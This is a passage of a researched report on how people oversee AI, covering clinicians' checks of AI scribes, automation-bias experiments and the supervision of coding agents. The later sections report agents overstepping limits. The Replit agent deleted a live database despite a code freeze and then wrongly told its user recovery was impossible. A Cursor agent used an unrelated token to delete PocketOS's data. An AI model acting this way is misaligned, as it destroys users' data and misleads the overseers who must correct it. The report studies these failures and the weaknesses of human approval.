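Doctors sometimes reacted to a nurse's warning with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said that when doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The warnings also upset the usual hierarchy, because nurses were now telling doctors which patients needed attention.

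Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses developed new ways of delivering the warnings, and used what they knew about the team's schedules, to get the warnings accepted. Elish and Watkins call this repair work. They aimed to describe it rather than count errors, so their study has no catch rate. The study does show that a correct warning, or a nurse's correct doubt about one, helps the patient only if the doctor listens.

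### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Researchers have since had far more material from AI scribes, because software can record every change between the draft and the signed note. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors volunteered to try a scribe for two months in 2024 and to check some of its drafts for errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that, of 356 drafts, about 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained invented material, and 9.3% included something from the conversation by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. One draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient.

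Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could have caused serious harm if it had stayed in the record, such as a wrong dose or an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot would have started with such an error. If doctors had caught 95% of those, 20 would have remained. The real figure is unknown because Taylor and colleagues did not check the signed notes against what happened in the consultation. Their count also includes only errors that the doctors noticed when asked to look for them.

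The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of the words. But the amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors caught. The ear, nose and throat specialists typically changed about a third of the words in a draft, even though they gave full marks for safety to all 26 drafts they assessed.

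Studies of doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes suggest that they change much more than style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) reports that, across 200 consultations, the most common edits concerned orders such as laboratory tests (40%), symptoms (30%) and prescriptions (27%), while style accounted for only 7%. Some of these edits corrected facts, and others added specialist detail. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when doctors replaced text, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. One possible reason is that an AI scribe can only work from what people say aloud, and doctors may have doubts they don't mention in front of the patient.

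*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) describes clinicians who either edit heavily or avoid errors by using the AI scribe only for sections they consider reliable. A count of corrections would make their software look better than it is, because it would leave out text they discarded or never requested.

Doctors seem similarly wary of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. This suggests that clinicians read the drafts, but a doctor who shortens a reply and softens its tone may still miss a wrong dose.

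The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is encouraging but may not carry over to AI scribes, because doctors who dictate a note have chosen every word and can recognise a wrong one, whereas an AI scribe selects what to include. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is absent.

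Careful checking also takes time. In one simulation that the review cites, clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit each draft. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, an April 2026 talk, the emergency physician Lee describes a doctor who signs a note in five seconds between patients, but gives no figures on how common this is. If the law of stretched systems holds here, clinicians will spend much of the time a scribe saves on extra patients rather than on checking.

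### Nurses who read what they did not witness

Nurses often have to rely on AI-written text about events they did not see, whereas a doctor who edits an AI scribe's draft was in the room. At Children's Health in Dallas, surgeons began using an AI tool in 2026 that summarises their notes for the nurses who receive patients in intensive care. In *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, Hagland (2026) reports on a review in which nurses assessed 117 summaries for nine qualities and compared them with the surgeons' own versions.

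The AI's summaries did better on seven of the nine. Nurses found them thorough, useful and easy to understand, partly because the tool replaced surgeons' abbreviations with plain English. But they were not always accurate or up to date. Lindsey Patto, who helped lead the project, said some passages made nurses pause and wonder whether the surgeon had meant that.

A reader who was not in the operating theatre would struggle to spot those weaknesses. A nurse can tell from the page whether a summary is clear, but not whether a drain came out an hour ago. The review measured how good the summaries seemed, not how many errors nurses would have caught during a normal shift. Ratings of this kind can also be unreliable. The nine qualities come from a widely used scale for clinical notes, and Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two sets of ratings on that scale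 barely agreed.

Nurses also correct AI output in their record-keeping. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a nurse who tries to make sense of AI-generated chart summaries and orders, looks for errors and suggests corrections. By the end of her night shift, she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences, and AI Now is an advocacy group critical of the AI industry. The report draws on focus groups with nurses, which can show that nurses do this work and what it is like, but not how often they do it or how many errors they miss. Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

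Some of this checking is easier than the rest. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes an Epic tool that records a nurse's conversation with a patient and fills in details such as a pain score, which the nurse then reviews and files. If the patient said seven and the screen shows four, the nurse has a good chance of noticing. Susan's chart summaries are harder to check because they may cover days when she was not on the ward. She would have to search the underlying notes or ask a colleague, and she may not have time for either on a busy shift.

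### What made errors visible

People in these studies who corrected the software generally knew something they had not learned from it, often because they had taken part in the event in question. At the same workshop where Lee spoke, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," but Yazdany knew the note was wrong, having made the decision to stop the drug. A pharmacist with only the note would have seen an ordinary instruction.

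Fox and colleagues tested three AI scribes and found that two of them recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor on the phone knows that no examination took place, but another doctor who reads the note later may take the findings as fact.

Workers can catch some errors from general knowledge of the job, even if they don't remember the event. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that Dutch cardiologists found their AI scribe had turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), which was obviously wrong. They also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which is normal in a cancer clinic but odd coming from a cardiologist. A wrong but plausible dose of a heart drug would be much harder to spot this way.

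Operators who can't rely on memory can check the original records, as they did in Allegheny County, if they have access to them, time to look, and records free of the same error. Lee warns that an AI summary may draw on earlier AI-written notes and treat a mistake in them as confirmed history. A nurse who checks such a summary against those notes will find that the two agree. In Allegheny, the fault affected the values the software retrieved but left the records intact. If the records had been wrong too, call workers would have had only the caller's account to go on.

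## Why do operators miss failures they could have seen?

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct wrong scores because they had the caller's account and the original records. Other operators have had information just as good and still accepted a machine's mistake. Psychologists began to study this in pilots in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since run similar experiments on doctors who use AI.

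### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can cause two types of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a nurse misses a deteriorating patient because no sepsis alert appeared. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system even though other evidence contradicts it.

The idea comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights with automation failures for pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports an error rate of around 55% in these early simulator studies, in situations where pilots could have found the mistake by checking their other instruments.

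Pilots also miss things without automation, so a high error rate alone does not prove that automation caused the errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether it does. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

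Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students who worked alone.

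On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. However, those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can rely on a machine to monitor for them even when they doubt its accuracy.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

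Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each image, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI, then gave their own on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten supposed AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

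| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

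*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 experiment with a commercial AI tool. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

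Readers did better with the tool on the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. The share they correctly judged healthy rose from 21% to 39%, whereas their accuracy on the cancers it left unmarked fell to 39%. The study had only ten readers, and they always read without AI first, so the second reading itself could explain some of the change.

Doctors can ask a language model about almost any case and get advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

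Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends more on how doctors respond to plausible mistakes than on the model used, ChatGPT-4o, which is now old.

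Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with passages from its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors usually kept their own answer in these cases (31 of 48), but gave up a correct answer about a third of the time. Nearly all of these doctors had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since.

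Other research also finds that novices are more vulnerable to automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than others do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 radiology residents, more training reduced the odds of this bias by about 90%. But the sample was small, and the residents read descriptions of scans, not the images.

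Some trials found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, but only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have been wrong about some of those cases even without the AI.

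*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied from the chatbot in real consultations. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. Doctors evidently did not copy its text wholesale, although their notes could still contain a few of its errors.

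The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors. They do not measure how often doctors catch such advice in everyday practice, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, how hard the mistakes were to spot and what other evidence the doctors had.

### Attention and rare errors

Attention also declines when people watch for something that seldom happens, as in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. This can happen even without automated advice. A person watching ten quiet screens may miss a change on one because their mind has wandered.

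Automated advice can also direct attention away from a problem. Chen and colleagues used cameras to track where readers looked. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers using it fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it) and for slightly less time. These differences are small next to the 32-point fall in detection. Readers may therefore have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were harmless because the tool had not marked them.

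People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. After many searches that turn up nothing, people stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits save time and prevent false alarms, but they cause more misses. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct AI drafts in a row has learned to expect the next one to be correct.

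Experiments with frequent AI errors are hard to apply to a reliable system. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half of the cases the treatment group saw in Pakistan. If operators see one error in 1,000 outputs, the low-prevalence effect should make them miss a larger share of errors than they would in these experiments. The lung pathology trial, with an error rate of 2.3%, is closer to the conditions operators of good systems face.

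### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Checking competes with other work. Skitka's students had to keep the joystick on target the whole time, so each glance at a gauge took attention away from that task. The aid did not improve their tracking or make the job feel easier. In Chen's experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for a case without AI marks to 34 seconds for one with four or more. A radiologist with a long list of scans may not have the extra nine seconds. None of these experiments varied the time limit, so they cannot show how many errors were due to haste.

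Even for an operator who is not in a hurry, a proper check may take nearly as long as the task itself. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to write a letter about a benefit claim and eight minutes to check an AI's draft against the file. Using the draft and checking it carefully saves only two minutes per letter. If one draft in 100 contains an error, careful checking takes 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours, per faulty draft. Skimming a draft takes one minute, which saves nine, and makes no difference to the 99 correct letters.

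*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check independently, such as a summary that may have left something out.

Skimming can be a sensible response to a manager's targets rather than a sign of laziness or credulity, particularly if the operator gets the credit for speed while a patient or claimant suffers from the mistake. Telling such an operator to be more careful does not give them more time to check.

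### When the AI improves and the reviewer gets worse

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system makes fewer of them, but this does not necessarily make the work less safe. The number of errors that get through depends on both the AI's error rate and the share that reviewers catch.

If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 60% of them, four errors get through. If a new version makes only one error in 1,000 cases, but the reviewer now expects the output to be right and catches only 20% of errors, an average of 0.8 errors get through. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the AI improves less than that, or if it improves and later deteriorates.

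| Situation | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Much better AI | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Somewhat better AI | 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Better AI that later deteriorates | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

With the much better AI, 80% fewer errors get through. An organisation that kept the old version because it made reviewers more alert would harm more people. In Skitka's experiment, too, the students with the aid did better overall, even though they missed more of the events it failed to announce.

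But the reviewer now prevents one error in every 5,000 cases, down from 30. If they also wrongly change one good output in every 5,000, the review does not reduce the total number of errors. The organisation still pays for it, and may still describe it to regulators and patients as an independent safeguard. It would be better to spend some of the reviewer's time on the cases where an error would do the most harm, or on a different kind of check.

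The low catch rate becomes dangerous if the AI deteriorates, for example after a faulty update or when it is used on a new group of patients. If its error rate returns to 10 in 1,000 while the reviewer still catches 20%, eight errors get through, twice as many as with the original AI. Several mistakes might make the reviewer more alert, but only if the reviewer notices them.

The World Economic Forum article argues that better AI can weaken human oversight. That is plausible, but weaker oversight doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. In this example, if the catch rate falls to 20%, an AI that halves its error rate brings no improvement in safety, but one that cuts its errors by 90% does. Managers need to measure both the error rate and the catch rate to know which case they are in. They should also consider how serious the remaining errors are, because one fatal mistake can outweigh several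 misspelt names.

### The school bus in Austin

A human check can also turn a safe action into an unsafe one, as appears to have happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives an account of the incident that may change as the investigation continues.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms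 were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic prompted the robotaxi's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. It also omits why the agent answered no, what the agent could see on the screen and how long the reply took. The agent may have had a poor view, felt rushed or rarely received questions whose right answer was yes. Automation bias is not an obvious explanation, because the robotaxi had stopped and its question did not recommend driving on.

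As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

The remote assistant's answer is also only part of a wider problem with school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a software defect that made robotaxis set off again after stopping for a bus whose signals were still active. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected vehicles by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. But according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after that update. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out why and whether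 the fix was adequate. Until it reports, nobody outside the investigation can say how many of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### Do warnings, second checks and explanations help?

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried this with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias and how to avoid both types of error. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

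Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference. Adding a second person did not help either, possibly because people make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an earlier experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the standard training, but they did not miss fewer unannounced events. The Pakistani trial also suggests that general teaching has limits, since its doctors had taken a course on AI and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Practice on realistic faults may work better than a warning.

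Another approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This makes them examine the case and leaves a record of any change of mind. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Diagnostic performance combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so this result does not show which order better protects doctors against bad advice.

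Judging first does not fully protect operators from the model's errors. All of the doctors Chanda and colleagues studied had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and they still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions where the model was wrong. Doctors also save little time with the AI if they have to diagnose every case alone first, so a manager under pressure to increase output may be tempted to drop the rule.

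In several experiments, explanations of how an AI reached its answer have helped people find its mistakes less than hoped. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations that contained errors still made doctors more likely to agree with the AI's diagnoses.

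Citations have a similar weakness. The dermatology doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the passages supported the model's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can discuss the right disease without supporting the specific claim, and a busy reader may not notice. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

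The same doctors also benefited from citations. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they saw support in the sources and 34% if they did not. Removing citations might therefore protect some correct judgements but leave more mistakes uncorrected. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when a search has found only weak evidence, or that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that merely covers the same subject.

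A confidence display shows how sure the AI is, so that people can concentrate on doubtful cases. It helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In Chen's mammography experiment, the tool showed a suspicion score out of 100 next to each area it marked. On one healthy mammogram, where the scores were 35, 35 and 10, six out of ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, but the experiment did not compare readers who saw scores with readers who saw only the marks, so the effect of the scores alone is unknown.

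Chen and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks, because these slow readers down. These aims conflict unless the AI improves, since a tool that marks fainter signs of cancer will usually mark more healthy tissue.

Confidence scores, explanations and "Verify" prompts are also limited because they accompany only what the AI has put on the screen. If the tool fails to mark a cancer, the operator has no score or explanation to question. Having the operator judge first covers such cases, because they examine the whole image before the AI can influence them. An organisation that cannot do this for every case could reserve it for those in which a missed problem would do the most damage.

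## What changes when operators supervise AI agents that act on their own?

The doctors in those experiments could reject a wrong answer before anyone acted on it. An AI agent acts on its own answers by editing files, running commands or changing a customer's booking, and then uses the result to choose its next step. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who adopted them first. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

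### How one wrong premise leads to the next

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes losing track of an agent. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform relies on a state file, a list of what already exists, but Grigorev had left it on his old computer. Without the list, Terraform began to build everything from scratch.

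Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why. He found the cause, but some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system behind his online courses. The agent then proposed deleting the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, which seemed logical to him because Terraform had created them. The command deleted the live system, including two and a half years of students' work. He found out when he checked the course website and it was down.

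The last command looked reasonable, and to reject it Grigorev would have needed to know that a file had changed several steps earlier. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, links this kind of failure to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine does what would be right if its records matched the real world, but they don't.

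An operator who wants to step in has to work out what the agent has done, what assumptions it is working from and what it will do next. The agent keeps working during this time unless the operator stops it first. Grigorev stopped the agent once, at a sensible moment, but still lost the database an hour later.

### Approving each action

One way to supervise an agent is to require a person's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This can prevent harm, but in practice people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

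Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so that rate would be fine if the 3% that users reject were the dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

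The testers rejected only six commands that the automated check let through, so combining the two would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when they have something to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making the automated check its default. But a survey from outside the company, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), also found careless approvals among 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users hear of more incidents and get more approval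 requests.

Even an operator who reads each approval request carefully may not have enough information to judge it. A request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

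Writing rules in advance does not necessarily work better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the agent's task than action-by-action approval or an AI reviewer did. Even so, people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

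### Watching, with the power to interrupt

The other way to supervise an agent is to let it work and stop it when something looks wrong. Experienced users move toward this approach. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions people did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

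Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, though differently. That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Users who approve every action can reject one at the prompt and have little need to interrupt, so switching to automatic approval would raise the interruption rate even if they watched no more closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, or how many interruptions came too late.

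Not all operators watch an agent the whole time it works. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed also set limits in advance or reviewed the work afterwards. How closely they checked depended partly on trust and time pressure. Most developers told Wu and colleagues that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

Operators also have a growing amount to watch. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. An operator who checks only after 45 minutes has to work out much of what the agent has already done.

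Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help when an instruction is vague, but they would not have helped Grigorev much, because the old state file was complete and nothing in it showed that it was the wrong one.

Human review is probably more useful for plans than for single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but users can compare a plan with what they wanted, which is hard to do with one line of code. Anthropic makes the automated check the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

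### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from Replit, whose tools write software from plain-English instructions. According to SaaStr's account, he had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

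Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged running unauthorised commands. It also told him that nobody could restore the database because it had destroyed every version. This was false and the data was recovered, but SaaStr says the answer nearly prevented the recovery. An operator in that position needs information about backups from a source other than the agent that caused the damage.

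The warnings failed because they were only text. Replit's software had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent was working directly on the live database. SaaStr accepts some blame because its team hadn't realized that the test and live versions shared one database.

TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. SaaStr describes the agent's answer about recovery as deception, but Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which could explain a wrong answer without any attempt to conceal. Replit also added one-click restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to a true freeze.

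### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

The second case has first-hand accounts from both sides. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

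Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but that was far too late to interrupt anything. The newest backup he could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Rental staff who had never used the agent, and may not have known it existed, therefore did much of the containment.

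Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters, whether or not the customer has set up backups. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

The two accounts conflict over the token and the backups. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, but he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also writes that the deletion wiped the backups, while Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable. Both men have a commercial interest in who is blamed,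 and Crane had already contacted lawyers.

When a customer deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, they had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same request, the deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

The Financial Times reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The Decoder attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and drew no customer enquiries. It also denies that a second event the newspaper reported affected its cloud business. Fortune (2026) later wrote that internal documents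 had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone before a meeting about the incidents.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. An agent may have chosen a drastic step, and loose permissions may have allowed it. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which brings back a human check where mistakes do the most damage.

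### Woods's proposals for joint work

In a December 2025 presentation, Woods argues that designers should treat people and agents as working together on the same tasks and plan for times when their coordination breaks down.

Investigators should study how automation helped and hindered people during an incident, as well as what started it. The re-analysis of aviation incidents that Woods cites also found that crews were sometimes unsure which system had authority over what, and that changes in the automation's settings could be hidden from them. Control then passed back to the crew late and abruptly. The swapped state file in Grigorev's case was a similar hidden change.

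Operators also need help managing the configuration, which means knowing which agents are running and what powers they have, and adjusting both as events unfold. Crane did not know what his token could do until the agent had used it. A third proposal is a "What's Next" diagram, which shows what each agent is about to do so that people can keep up without reading everything it has done. The fourth is to have people and agents adapt before either is overloaded, which preserves capacity for manoeuvre. Finally, developers should test people and agents together by interrupting their shared work with a surprise and seeing whether they can resume it.

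These are proposals, and Woods presents no trials with current coding agents. He cites demonstrations of the fourth proposal in flight automation and online services, but says What's Next diagrams exist only as custom examples, without tools that would work at scale. The displays would also need to be specific. One that announced "destroy the duplicates" would have reassured Grigorev, who needed to see a list of what the command was about to delete.

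### Agents that ask for help when staff are stretched

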